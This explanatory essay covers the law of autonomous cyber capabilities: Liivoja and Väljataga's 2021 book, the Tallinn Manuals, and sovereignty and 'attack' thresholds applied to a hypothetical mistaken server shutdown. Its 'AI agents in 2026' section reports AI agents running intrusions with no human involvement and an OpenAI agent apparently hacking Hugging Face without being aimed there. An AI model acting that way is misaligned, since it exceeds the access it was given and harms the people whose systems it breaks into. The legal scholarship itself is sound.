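# Rain Liivoja and the Law and the Future of War Group on Autonomous Cyber Capabilities

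## The book, the people behind it and the Tallinn Manuals

Rain Liivoja is a professor of law at the University of Queensland in Australia who works on how international law governs military technology. He and Ann Väljataga, a legal researcher at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, edited *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a collection of thirteen chapters. They use the term "autonomous cyber capability" for software for cyber operations that can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. A cyber operation is the use of software or networks to achieve an effect in or through computer systems. The contributors, most of them lawyers, work out which existing rules bind the states and people who use such software, and who is responsible for the harm it causes.

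Until then, international lawyers had mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate forums. Liivoja and Väljataga found this odd, because the two subjects share much of their technology, law and strategy. Their introduction reviews where the two might have been discussed together. One such place was the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. In the report of its 2018 session, the group agreed that a state developing a weapon with autonomous functions must consider safeguards against hacking and false data. The group thus treated cyber operations as a danger to the weapon, but it "studiously avoided" the idea that the weapon might itself be software.

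US officials deliberately left cyber capabilities out of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons systems. For this the editors rely on Paul Scharre, who led the drafting and recalled in *Army of None* (2018) that time was short and the subject was already complicated enough. Participants in a UN working group on information technology and security noted in 2019 that autonomous features could make the technology less predictable and so create mistrust, but they did not think this changed the basic legal questions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the international law on cyber operations, mentions autonomous operation only in its definitions of "software agents" and "worms".

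Autonomous cyber capabilities already existed during this time. The famous example is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that was discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get in, but then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers. The editors argue more broadly that cyber tools have some autonomy from the start, because programmers write them ahead of time to do a particular job.

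### The law that applies

International humanitarian law, which military lawyers often call the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Article 36 requires a state to conduct a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be lawful.

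States also have duties to one another in peacetime. They may not use force against each other except in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's authority, and they may not coerce another state in matters it is free to decide for itself. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation can also breach a state's sovereignty, that is, its authority over its own territory.

The law of state responsibility sets out the consequences when a state breaks one of these rules. The first step is attribution, the legal finding that the conduct counts as the state's own, which is notoriously hard with cyber operations. An injured state may then take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press the responsible state to comply. Individuals are responsible separately under international criminal law, where knowledge and intent matter far more than they do between states.

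In his introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who directed the project, warns that an "armed attack" is an operation grave enough to justify self-defence, whereas an "attack" in humanitarian law is a type of military operation within a conflict that has already begun. A cyber operation can therefore be an "attack" without being an "armed attack".

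### The Tallinn Manuals

In 2009 the CCDCOE, which had opened in Tallinn a year after the 2007 cyber-attacks on Estonia, invited an independent group of experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare. Twenty lawyers and practitioners produced the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). It consists of 95 "black-letter" rules, short statements of what the law is. A commentary under each gives the rule's source in treaty or custom, explains how the experts read it in the cyber context and records where they disagreed. (Custom, in international law, is practice that states follow because they regard it as binding.)

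The first Manual covered the gravest cyber operations, those that involve the use of force or take place in armed conflict. Most cyber incidents meet neither condition, so the centre commissioned a second edition that added peacetime law. According to the CCDCOE, nineteen experts wrote *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which has 154 rules and supersedes the first edition.

Neither edition has any official status. The experts acted in a personal capacity, and Schmitt stresses that the text does not represent NATO, the centre or any state. The Dutch foreign ministry convened delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations in The Hague to comment unofficially on drafts of the second edition. A rule that correctly states customary law binds states because it is custom, and the experts' agreement cannot make an incorrect rule binding. Government legal advisers, the intended readers, consult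 the Manuals anyway because few treaties deal directly with cyber operations and states keep most of their own practice secret.

The experts included a rule only if they all accepted its wording, so their disagreements appear in the commentary instead. Schmitt, writing about such projects generally in the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals*, considers the commentary the most important part. The experts also covered only the law as it stood in June 2016, not what it should become. With so little public practice to go on, it is not very surprising that they only defined autonomy. But they could have asked how the existing rules apply to software that acts alone, which is more or less the subject of the 2021 book.

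A reviewer for the Estonian think tank ICDS, in *The Tallinn Manual as an international event* (2013), welcomed the first Manual but complained that the group included no scholar from a former Warsaw Pact country and regularly cited the military manuals of only four states: Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The objection has some force, because customary law comes from the practice of states at large, and experts from a few allied countries may mistake their own governments' habits for it. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* that Gill edited (2014), conceded that nobody had tried for geographical balance and that the group's authority was "not to be exaggerated". The ICDS reviewer thought the organisers should have found Rain Liivoja, among others.

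Liivoja gave his own assessment in the same yearbook, in *Law in the Virtual Battlespace* (2013), a chapter written with Tim McCormack of the University of Melbourne. The chapter opens by arguing that a government should protect its networks before a catastrophe, and that its citizens would have reason to feel aggrieved if it did not. Liivoja and McCormack expected much less foresight in international lawmaking. States tend to make or clarify law only after a major event has exposed the need, and new law has seldom arrived in time to prevent a disaster. The Manual came unusually early by that standard, since most cyber attacks up to then had done fairly mild damage, such as defacing government websites or making them temporarily unavailable.

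The rest of the chapter concerns humanitarian law. According to the abstract in the ICRC's *IHL Bibliography* (2014), it comments on how the experts drafted the Manual and then on a few topics where the law of armed conflict is difficult to apply to cyber operations: when such operations count as hostilities and how the duty to distinguish civilians applies to them, what limits bind operations that fall short of an attack, military occupation, and neutrality. Liivoja has remained interested in the limits on operations short of an attack ever since.

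### From a working paper to a book

Liivoja studied law at Tartu, in Estonia, before taking a doctorate in Helsinki, and he has served on Estonian delegations to meetings on humanitarian law and arms control. On the University of Queensland's page *Professor Rain Liivoja*, he says he is interested in how the law responds, or fails to respond, to technological change in the military. At Queensland he has led the Law and the Future of War research group, whose members write mainly about uncrewed ships and aircraft, autonomous weapons and legal review. The group's catalogue, the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*, lists only two papers under cyber operations, and one of them is the working paper from which the book grew.

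The idea for the book came from Maarja Naagel, who wrote that working paper with Liivoja and Väljataga. The CCDCOE published the paper in 2019 under the title later used for the book. In this exploratory paper, the three identified questions that autonomy makes harder, including whether a state can commit prohibited intervention without intending to, what mental state a person must have to be liable, and whether software can judge how severe an attack is or take precautions. In 2020, the journal *International Law Studies* published five articles on such questions in volume 96. Slightly different versions became chapters 5, 7, 8, 9 and 13 of the book, which the CCDCOE published in 2021.

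| Chapter | Author | Affiliation in 2021 | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann Väljataga, Rain Liivoja | CCDCOE; Queensland group | Introduction |
| 2 | Tim McFarland | Queensland group | The concept of autonomy |
| 3 | Tanel Tammet | Tallinn University of Technology | Autonomous cyber defence |
| 4 | Daniel Trusilo, Thomas Burri | University of St Gallen | Ethical evaluation of autonomous software |
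| 5 | Ashley Deeks | University of Virginia | Democratic accountability |
| 6 | Dustin Lewis | Harvard Law School | Preconditions for applying the law |
| 7 | Michael Schmitt | University of Reading; CCDCOE | Sovereignty and intervention |
| 8 | Peter Margulies | Roger Williams University | Proportionality and precautions |
| 9 | Eric Talbot Jensen | Brigham Young University | Precautions |
| 10 | Alec Tattersall, Damian Copeland | Royal Australian Air Force; legal practitioner | Legal review |
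| 11 | Samuli Haataja | Griffith University | Attribution to states |
| 12 | Abhimanyu George Jain | Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies | Individual responsibility for war crimes |
| 13 | Russell Buchan, Nicholas Tsagourias | University of Sheffield | Command responsibility |

Only two of the seventeen contributors, Liivoja and McFarland, belonged to the Queensland group. Copeland later wrote on weapons reviews with Liivoja and their Queensland colleague Lauren Sanders, but the book's notes on contributors did not list him at Queensland in 2021. So the definition of autonomy is the group's work, but contributors from elsewhere wrote most of the legal argument built on it. It would be a mistake to credit Liivoja with every position in the volume.

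Liivoja and Väljataga think the question is whether humans, states and international organisations can comply with the law while using an autonomous system, since they bear the legal obligations. People sometimes ask instead whether the system itself can comply, above all with rules that call for judgement, such as proportionality. If the software can make a legally required assessment, its operator may choose to rely on it. Otherwise, people must decide in advance, intervene in real time, restrict where the software runs, or combine these. The editors conclude that autonomy makes the legal assessment more complicated, but they doubt that it calls for a wholly new body of rules.

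The book is closely tied to the Tallinn Manuals. It has the same host institution, and Schmitt, who directed both editions of the Manual, wrote the chapter on sovereignty and intervention. Tsagourias had assessed the first Manual's rules on the use of force in the same yearbook as Liivoja and McCormack. Unlike the Tallinn experts, the book's contributors did not have to agree. They read and commented on one another's chapters, but each chapter gives only its own authors' opinions. This makes the book less useful to a government lawyer in one respect, because none of its statements about what states must do has the endorsement of a whole group of experts. But the contributors could argue for new readings of the law, which the Tallinn experts had ruled out for themselves. The editors, for example, suggest that command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or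 punish subordinates' crimes, might with some adjustment extend to a person in charge of autonomous software.

### Where the manuals stand in 2026

A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is under way. Schmitt's curriculum vitae at the University of Texas School of Law lists him as editor of Tallinn Manual 3.0 since 2020, and he discussed the plans with Liivoja in *International Law in Cyber Space and the Tallinn Manuals*, an episode of the Law and the Future of War podcast. The University of Queensland published the podcast until July 2024, when the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, of which Liivoja is a director, took over. Queensland also published the reports of the expert meetings on legal review that he helped to run in 2023 and 2024, and the institute published the 2025 one.

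Schmitt is also leading a project with Sean Watts at the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, part of the US Military Academy at West Point. The *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* is meant to guide commanders and legal advisers, and its authors will consult state representatives, as the Tallinn experts did. Drafting began in January 2025. The Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held a workshop that October for the section on AI-enabled cyber operations, and another workshop in April 2026 covered state responsibility. The Lieber Institute expects the work to run into 2027. The section on cyber operations, if it appears as planned, will cover in manual form some of what the 2021 book covered in signed essays.

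No public record shows Liivoja taking part in either manual. He was a senior fellow of the Lieber Institute and a visiting scholar at the CCDCOE, but his University of Queensland profile mentions neither manual. The Lieber Institute's account of its manual names nobody from Queensland.

Liivoja still writes about the Tallinn experts' disagreements. In *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), a September essay for the Lieber Institute's website, he says the lower threshold of an attack has been the hardest question to answer in the law on cyber operations. It split the groups that drafted the Manuals and still divides states. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise found that more than a decade of UN talks had produced no common understanding of how humanitarian law applies to cyber operations. Liivoja also notes in his essay that states discuss information technology, AI,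 autonomous weapon systems and space technology in separate forums, and sometimes discuss the same technology in several forums at once.

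## What it means for a cyber capability to be autonomous

Liivoja and Väljataga call software autonomous if it performs a task without real-time human interaction, even when it cannot learn and is not particularly sophisticated. They chose this broad definition so that the book would cover as many legal problems as possible, not only those that human-like artificial intelligence might raise.

They add that autonomy is a matter of degree and belongs to particular functions, so a system can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another. Tim McFarland, Liivoja's colleague in the Queensland group, gives the example of a cyber weapon that finds possible targets by itself but needs a person's approval before attacking them. It makes little sense to ask whether that weapon as a whole is autonomous.

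The 2019 working paper by Liivoja, Naagel and Väljataga was slightly stricter, reserving the term "autonomous cyber capability" for software that performs "some significant function with a significant degree of autonomy". They accepted that what counts as significant would vary. Schmitt's chapter adopts this wording. He takes it to cover most systems that a person only supervises ("on the loop") or leaves alone ("out of the loop"), but not those in which a person directs each action ("in the loop"). The book's introduction omits the requirement of significance, without which the term covers almost any program that runs unattended.

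### Control in advance

McFarland's chapter gives the most detailed account of the concept. He starts by asking what scientists and engineers were trying to build when they called their software and machines "autonomous". They wanted systems that govern themselves. He explains what this involves by looking at how a system relates to its environment and its operator.

To govern itself in an environment, software needs an encoded goal that represents the task somebody wants done. It must also be able to sense its surroundings, act on them, and select the action that best serves the goal as conditions change. McFarland borrows a description of this process from Hussein Abbass, Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid, who write about trust in autonomous systems. The software compares what it senses with its goal and selects an action to reduce the difference.

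The system's relation to its operator is a matter of how long a person can leave it alone while it works. People still shape what it does during that time, because programmers wrote its instructions and whoever started the software gave it a task and limits. A computer can only run its program, and any apparent choice comes from further instructions. McFarland therefore describes autonomy as "a form of control" that people exercise before an operation, whereas the pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft exercises control during it.

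This is why he objects when lawyers describe autonomous weapons as "independent" or "without human control". He also warns against guessing at a system's behaviour from the label "autonomous", because handing a task to a computer does not by itself change how the task gets done. The word means only that a person will be less involved while the software runs.

Many writers on autonomous weapons divide systems into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". McFarland finds that they agree autonomous systems go beyond automated ones but disagree about how. Some require an ability to adapt, others a certain level of complexity, and others independence from the operator. He rejects sharp boundaries between the categories because sensing, acting and pursuing a goal all come in degrees. The categories also conflate how much a person takes part with how complex the behaviour is, although the two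 can vary separately. And a system's category can change during an operation, for example if it normally runs alone but refers a decision to a person when something unexpected happens. McFarland suggests that lawyers might do better to skip the classification and relate what the people and the software do to the conduct that the law regulates.

### Six cases, from a thermostat to the Cyber Grand Challenge

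A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. McFarland considers this the essence of autonomous behaviour, although hardly anyone calls so simple a device autonomous. A firewall also works without human help, examining traffic at the edge of a network and blocking whatever fails a set of programmed requirements. McFarland excludes most firewalls from the systems that concern regulators, because a firewall's task hardly changes.

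An intrusion prevention system might contain a firewall, determine whether network activity is malicious, reconfigure the firewall in response, and repair some of the damage, for example by removing infected email attachments. Its designers have given it several possible responses and some logic for choosing among them.

McFarland then imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of one type of enemy database. It damages any system that matches the description and otherwise keeps searching. The developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, even though the weapon seems to select them itself. This is his clearest illustration of control in advance, but it depends on a specific description. If the developers had written something vague, such as "any system that matters to the enemy's supply lines", they would have set a criterion but left much of the selection to the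 software.

Stuxnet had a great deal of autonomy while it ran, and its makers had also planned its behaviour with unusual care. They could not count on an internet connection inside the Iranian plant it targeted, so they put everything the worm needed to operate into its code. McFarland quotes researchers at the security company Symantec, who thought the makers would have needed the plant's design documents, a replica of its equipment for testing, and perhaps six months of work by five to ten core developers, as well as many other staff.

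The last case is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2016. In the final, seven systems competed for nearly twelve hours on an isolated network with no human help. Each had to find flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, repair its own copies and exploit its opponents' weaknesses. The designers could not know which flaws would turn up, so they set the goal and encoded a method for deciding which repairs to make, which opponents to attack and how to use limited resources, rather than specifying the steps in advance.

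All six count as autonomous under the book's definition, but they differ in how much the designers left open until the software was running. Liivoja and Väljataga conclude from such differences that some defensive software may be harder for lawyers than offensive software. States generally build offensive software for a single operation, so legal advisers can study the target and the expected effects beforehand. Defensive software that acts inside an adversary's network may have to identify the threat, trace its source and choose a response, possibly without anyone knowing in advance whether the law of armed conflict will apply.

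### Narrower ideas of autonomy

McFarland observes that people are more likely to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, replies in his chapter that most non-trivial automated systems are unpredictable in this way, because almost all of them contain bugs and nobody can predict all the data they will receive. Systems that use machine learning are especially hard to predict, yet typically have no autonomy "in a meaningful sense".

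Tammet is right that unpredictability cannot define autonomy. The objection leaves McFarland's account mostly intact, because he uses unpredictability to describe how people use the word "autonomous" and defines the capacity itself in other terms. But unpredictability still matters to his account for a reason he does not fully explain. If autonomy is control exercised in advance, then people control the software only to the extent that they can foresee what it will do.

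Trusilo and Burri also use a narrower definition than the editors. They distinguish "embodied" autonomous systems (robots) from "disembodied" ones (programs that carry out their own function rather than control a robot). Their earlier checklist for finding ethical problems in robots rated autonomy by independence from outside energy sources, independence from human control, interaction with the environment, learning and mobility. Software has essentially no separate energy supply and moves only by migrating through a network, so for disembodied systems they keep only independence from human control, interaction and learning, though a system need not be capable of all three. They exclude simple tools such as Adobe Photoshop, which can remove red eyes from a photograph at a click but pursues no high-level goal.

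They also notice that the boundaries of a software system are hard to identify in practice. A robot's body roughly shows where the system begins and ends, but a program can spread across many machines at no extra cost, so someone assessing it must first decide which code, data and computers belong to it. The editors' function-by-function approach does not remove this difficulty, because the assessor still has to know which components perform the function.

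### From the decision to deploy to responsibility

Liivoja and Väljataga base the legal analysis on four linked propositions. Autonomy is useful because software can outperform people, for example in speed, precision or the analysis of large datasets. Where it does, people cannot supervise every step without losing that advantage. The decision to use the software in particular circumstances is still a human judgment, so people can be responsible for its consequences. The editors therefore ask whether people, not the system, can comply with the law.

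The argument is convincing about who bears the legal duties. Its second step needs more support, because a person may well be able to watch how an operation is going and stop it, even though nobody can check a thousand decisions a second. Greater precision, unlike greater speed, is also compatible with waiting for approval.

In the 2022 article *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland examines how much intervention the law requires for weapons in armed conflict. He separates the direct operation of a weapon, such as aiming it, from the wider control that armed forces exercise through training, weapons reviews and rules of engagement. International humanitarian law sets no particular level of direct intervention, but it places duties on people, and they must be able to intervene enough to meet those duties. For that they need enough information about the attack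 and enough ability to change what the weapon does.

He does not think this means constant supervision. Armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight, and leave mines in place for long periods. The job of the person responsible for an autonomous weapon is to manage risk by watching for developments that make a violation unacceptably likely and responding to them. The risks specific to such weapons include control software failing in situations its developers did not prepare for, and a "runaway failure" that no person can stop. Unlike his 2021 chapter, the article treats control in advance as sometimes insufficient. It is about weapons generally, but the reasoning applies to software at least as well.

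Lewis's chapter partly supports the step from a human decision to responsibility for its consequences. He asks what is needed to apply international law satisfactorily, meaning in a way that serves a rule's purpose, helps people observe it and lets violators be held responsible. People in the state that uses the software arguably need to understand how it will perform in the particular circumstances and what effects it will have. They need to work out which law applies, judge beforehand whether the use would be lawful, and impose whatever limits the law requires before and during the operation. Afterwards they must be able to establish who did what and whether the software behaved as expected.

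Before outsiders, such as another state's legal advisers or the judges of an international court, can assess whether the operation broke a rule, they must be able to discover that it took place and connect it to a state or an international organisation. At the International Criminal Court, prosecutors and judges would need to connect the conduct to a particular person. Lewis insists that humans, not software, must make all these judgments, although he presents nearly every precondition as arguable.

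His list shows how much the editors' third proposition leaves out. A commander who starts a program without understanding what it is likely to do has made a human decision, but that decision is a poor basis for applying the law.

### AI agents in 2026

Tammet wrote in 2021 that complex AI-based tools were "slowly emerging from the early experimental stage" and were not mature enough for wide use. An intrusion detection system could produce millions of alerts a day. Researchers were training software to pick out the few that would interest an analyst, but the software became noticeably less accurate within a few months as traffic and attacks changed. Some armed forces were researching and beginning to deploy systems that could isolate a compromised computer, but these could also shut down something critical by mistake. Even the winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge had come last of fifteen in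 a similar tournament against human teams. Tammet thought attack was easier to automate than defence, but still considered AI far from replacing human specialists in complex attacks.

For attacks, that judgment is out of date. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes what the company's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used several AI agents against French websites, and that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model to plan and carry out the steps of a task. Until then, Google had mainly seen attackers use AI to speed up work that people still directed. Its analysts named no group or state, so Lewis's outsiders could not yet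 connect this operation to anyone.

In the same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. "AI-assisted" in the headline could still mean that humans directed much of the activity. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) advertises a defensive service based on Gemini models, but does not establish that the service could replace a specialist, which was Tammet's test.

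Agents like these are a problem for McFarland's claim that autonomous software, however advanced, is a sequence of "human-written instructions". People write the program that runs a language model, but the model's behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical values that come from training, so the code that programmers wrote does not specify what the agent should do next.

McFarland considered trained software, including software that keeps learning in use, and argued that the learning process "must be considered to represent the operator's intent". This is reasonable if an armed force trains a system for a particular job. But the company that trains a general-purpose model and the person who uses it are often strangers with different aims. The hackers in Google's report relied partly on leading language models that they had presumably not trained. Anthropic, which makes such models,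 banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Training can hardly represent the intent of users the developer is trying to keep out. Those users express their intent through the goal they set, the access and tools they provide, and the decision to start the agent.

Otto also mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, apparently without being aimed at specific targets. If nobody wanted the intrusion, calling it the operator's intent assigns responsibility without describing what anyone had in mind. McFarland's position is still attractive as a way of assigning responsibility, because people should not escape the consequences of using software merely by pointing out that it was trained. But it is much weaker as a claim about what a person intended, which a criminal court may have to decide.

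His idea of control in advance holds up better, since it does not really depend on who wrote the instructions. People control an agent in advance largely by choosing its goal and permissions, limiting where it can operate and keeping a way to stop it. The editors offer the reassurance that lawyers can study each offensive tool because states build it for one operation, but this does not apply to an agent that its users can send against many different targets. A state that gave such an agent a one-sentence goal and wide access would exercise some control in advance, though far less than the makers of Stuxnet did.

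## What states owe one another and civilians when they use such software

In a hypothetical case, State A runs defensive software that can act outside A's networks without anyone's approval. The software detects an intrusion, traces it to a server in State B and disables that server for six hours. The trace is wrong, and the server runs a hospital's booking system. The outage causes no physical damage and destroys no data.

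### Sovereignty in peacetime

Suppose states A and B are at peace. If A's armed forces operate the software, the operation counts as A's own, whatever its operators expected. The remaining question is whether A broke an obligation to B. Schmitt's chapter in the 2021 book covers sovereignty and prohibited intervention, the two rules he thinks cyber operations are most likely to break.

Under Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an operation can violate sovereignty through its effects on another state's territory. Physical damage is enough unless it is trivial. Schmitt reads the prevailing view as also including a permanent loss of function and damage that forces the owner to repair or replace components. The 2012 operation against the oil company Saudi Aramco, after which 35,000 computers needed new hard drives, meets that standard, but a six-hour outage does not.

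Some states set a much lower threshold. France declared in 2019 that any cyberattack on French systems, or any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means, breaches its sovereignty. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence*, finds a similar position in Iran's statements, whereas New Zealand denies that every unauthorised intrusion is a violation. So A's lawyers cannot say whether the outage was lawful without knowing which state's threshold applies. Schmitt suspects that many governments will avoid the French position because it would rule out operations of their own.

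An operation can also violate sovereignty, however little harm it does, by interfering with or usurping a function that belongs to governments alone, such as holding elections or enforcing the law. Managing a hospital's bookings is probably not such a function, though Schmitt counts a state's management of a pandemic as one. He also imagines police software that detects criminal activity and breaks into the computers involved to disable them or collect evidence. If those computers are abroad and the other state has not consented, this usurps that state's authority to police its own territory. On that reasoning, A would breach B's sovereignty if A's police ran the software against suspected criminals, even if a military operation with the same effects fell below the threshold of harm.

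The United Kingdom rejects this whole analysis. Its attorney general said in 2018 that current law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, only the prohibition of intervention and rules against more serious acts. Haataja names no other state that has expressly adopted this view. A 2017 memorandum from the US Department of Defense took the same view, but the United States has since moved away from it.

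Many more governments have published views on how international law applies to cyber operations since the book appeared, and The National (2026) puts the total at more than 100 states. It also reports that a UN working group negotiated for five years but only reaffirmed the existing rules. After some participants objected, the group removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force.

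### Mistake, intent and coercion

A did not intend to disable the wrong server or a hospital's bookings, but this makes no difference to whether it violated sovereignty. According to the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, whether a state must have intended the result depends on the specific rule. The rule on sovereignty does not require intent, and the Tallinn experts agreed that unintended effects can violate it.

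Schmitt thinks an honest and reasonable mistake should not excuse A, although it can excuse a state under human rights law and humanitarian law. A state owes reparations only for a wrongful act, so excusing A would leave B with the losses from A's error. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk.

This is a persuasive argument about who should pay. But a finding of breach also entitles B to take countermeasures if A refuses to make amends, which is a severe consequence for an error nobody could have foreseen. A rule that made A pay without finding it in breach might suit such accidents better, but the law of state responsibility, as Schmitt describes it, has no such rule.

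Prohibited intervention is different because coercion defines it, as the International Court of Justice held in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. Schmitt infers that the acting state must intend to deprive the other state of a choice. He therefore answers no to the 2019 working paper's question of whether a state could commit prohibited intervention unintentionally.

A therefore did not intervene in B's affairs, even if the outage disrupted B's health policy for an afternoon. Arguing that A was trying to stop B's hacking would not have helped B either. International law already governs operations into other countries, so B has no free choice about them for A to take away.

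The relevant intent for intervention is the intent to coerce. Haataja imagines a version of Stuxnet that uses machine learning to find its own way to disrupt Iran's enrichment plant. If a state released it to coerce Iran, that state would be responsible for intervention even if the software did technical damage nobody had planned, and it could not avoid responsibility by saying that it chose the goal and left the method to the program.

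Schmitt concludes that autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law". Whether the outage violated B's sovereignty depends on what happened to the server, not on whether an officer or a program chose the target. Autonomy only makes the effects harder to predict. He is right about sovereignty, but his conclusion is less secure where a legal test depends on what someone reasonably believed. In the server case, no officer believed anything about the server. If states accepted reasonable mistake as an excuse, lawyers would face a question of law about whether to examine the program's inference or the decision to trust the program.

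### Could A plead a countermeasure?

A countermeasure is lawful only as a response to an earlier wrongful act by the state it is aimed at. "The trace was wrong" could mean two things here. One is that B's intelligence service carried out the intrusion from another machine, so A hit the right state but the wrong server. A's plea might still succeed because, as Schmitt explains, a countermeasure may target systems, even private ones, that had nothing to do with the original operation, provided the purpose is to make the responsible state stop or make amends. A would still have to show that the intrusion was unlawful, which espionage by itself generally is not, and that the harm to B was proportionate to A's own injury.

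If somebody else carried out the intrusion, A is in a much worse position. The International Law Commission holds that a state takes countermeasures "at its peril" if its assessment proves unfounded. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed, because they wanted to limit the number of countermeasures and the risk of escalation. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake. The experts accepted that excuse for self-defence, where failing to respond can be disastrous, but self-defence requires an armed attack, and an ordinary intrusion falls far short of one.

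In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for the CCDCOE, Stroppa doubts that software could meet the conditions. Software can often identify the computer an operation came from, for instance by its IP address, but linking that computer to a government may take intelligence from human sources and other evidence that never passes through a network.

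The injured state must also call on the other state to stop before taking a countermeasure. Stroppa accepts that in an emergency it may skip announcing the countermeasure, but she thinks it must still make that call, which would rule out an instant automatic reply. Schmitt would let a state act without notice if it can make a cogent case for urgency, and he notes that France, the Netherlands and the United States all reject a duty of notice where notice would spoil the measure. Even on his view, A would have to show why this particular intrusion was urgent, and could not simply argue that its software always responds at once.

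A might plead necessity instead, which doesn't require a wrongful act or a known culprit. But the measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and disabling a machine that played no part in the intrusion could hardly have been the only way to stop it.

Haataja's paper describes a similar scenario, in which imaginary software called "Chaos" traces hostile operations to another state and disrupts the computers behind them. He agrees with Schmitt that autonomy raises no new legal issue, but he shares Liivoja and Väljataga's worry about defensive software and considers automatic "hack-backs" far harder to use lawfully than offensive tools. Stroppa would cautiously limit autonomous responses to retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. A could have blocked traffic from the server at the edge of its own network, which would not have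 breached anyone's sovereignty or lost the hospital its bookings.

### When disabling a server is an attack

Suppose A and B are at war. The most protective rules of humanitarian law apply only to attacks, although the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* notes that some rules limit every military operation. Liivoja's September 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute arranges the possible meanings of "attack" from narrowest to broadest, and the result for the server depends on which meaning is used.

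| A cyber operation is an attack if it ... | Position of the Tallinn 2.0 experts | Was disabling the server an attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| can never be one by itself, because it involves no violence | Rejected | No |
| is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy physical objects | Unanimous; the text of Rule 92 | No, unless A should have expected harm to patients |
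| causes a loss of function that requires new physical parts | Majority, as a form of damage | No; the server needed no new parts |
| disables a system, even without physical damage | Minority | Yes, unless six hours is too short to count |
| corrupts or destroys data, even if the system still works | Not adopted in Rule 92 | Not on this ground; no data were lost |

No state publicly defends the first position, though Liivoja suspects it may have silent supporters. Ukraine recently endorsed a combination of the second and third. According to ComplexDiscovery, Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while a larger group that includes France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand accepts loss of function, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Germany could therefore consider the same six hours an attack even if Israel did not.

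Under Rule 92, whether disabling the server was an attack depends on the harm that A should have expected. Patients might suffer if a hospital lost its appointments, and if A should have foreseen injuries, the operation was an attack even under this restrictive test. But the software chose the server, and nobody at A knew about the hospital. A's planners would have had to judge beforehand what harm to expect across all the servers that the software might disable, and the wider that range, the harder it is to say honestly that no one will get hurt.

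Liivoja regards the disagreement as a clear example of legal uncertainty after technological change. In his view, it arose because digital data became enormously valuable, which the drafters of Additional Protocol I could hardly have predicted in 1977, and not because "attack" and "object" were inherently vague. He had written earlier that most rules of humanitarian law are indifferent to technology and so need not change with each invention. But in the 2026 essay he adds that such indifference does not always prevent uncertainty.

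He would welcome new law on the point but considers broader treaty reform unrealistic for now. The law must therefore develop through operational guidance, national legislation and the positions that states publish. Their precise legal weight is unsettled, but he thinks they at least help to interpret the treaty and provide evidence of what states believe customary law to be. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, expect views to converge gradually but never completely. This method is slow, favours governments with the staff to write legal positions, and leaves the hospital without a certain answer in the meantime.

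### Precautions by the attacker

Even if disabling the server was not an attack, A still had duties toward the hospital. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. In 2018 Liivoja and Chris Jenks applied this duty to autonomous vehicles. They argued that designers should, for example, prevent an aircraft from crashing into civilian property when it loses contact with its operator. A comparable safeguard would be for A's software to check what else a server does before switching it off. Hospitals have further protection because the duty to respect medical units also covers operations that are not attacks.

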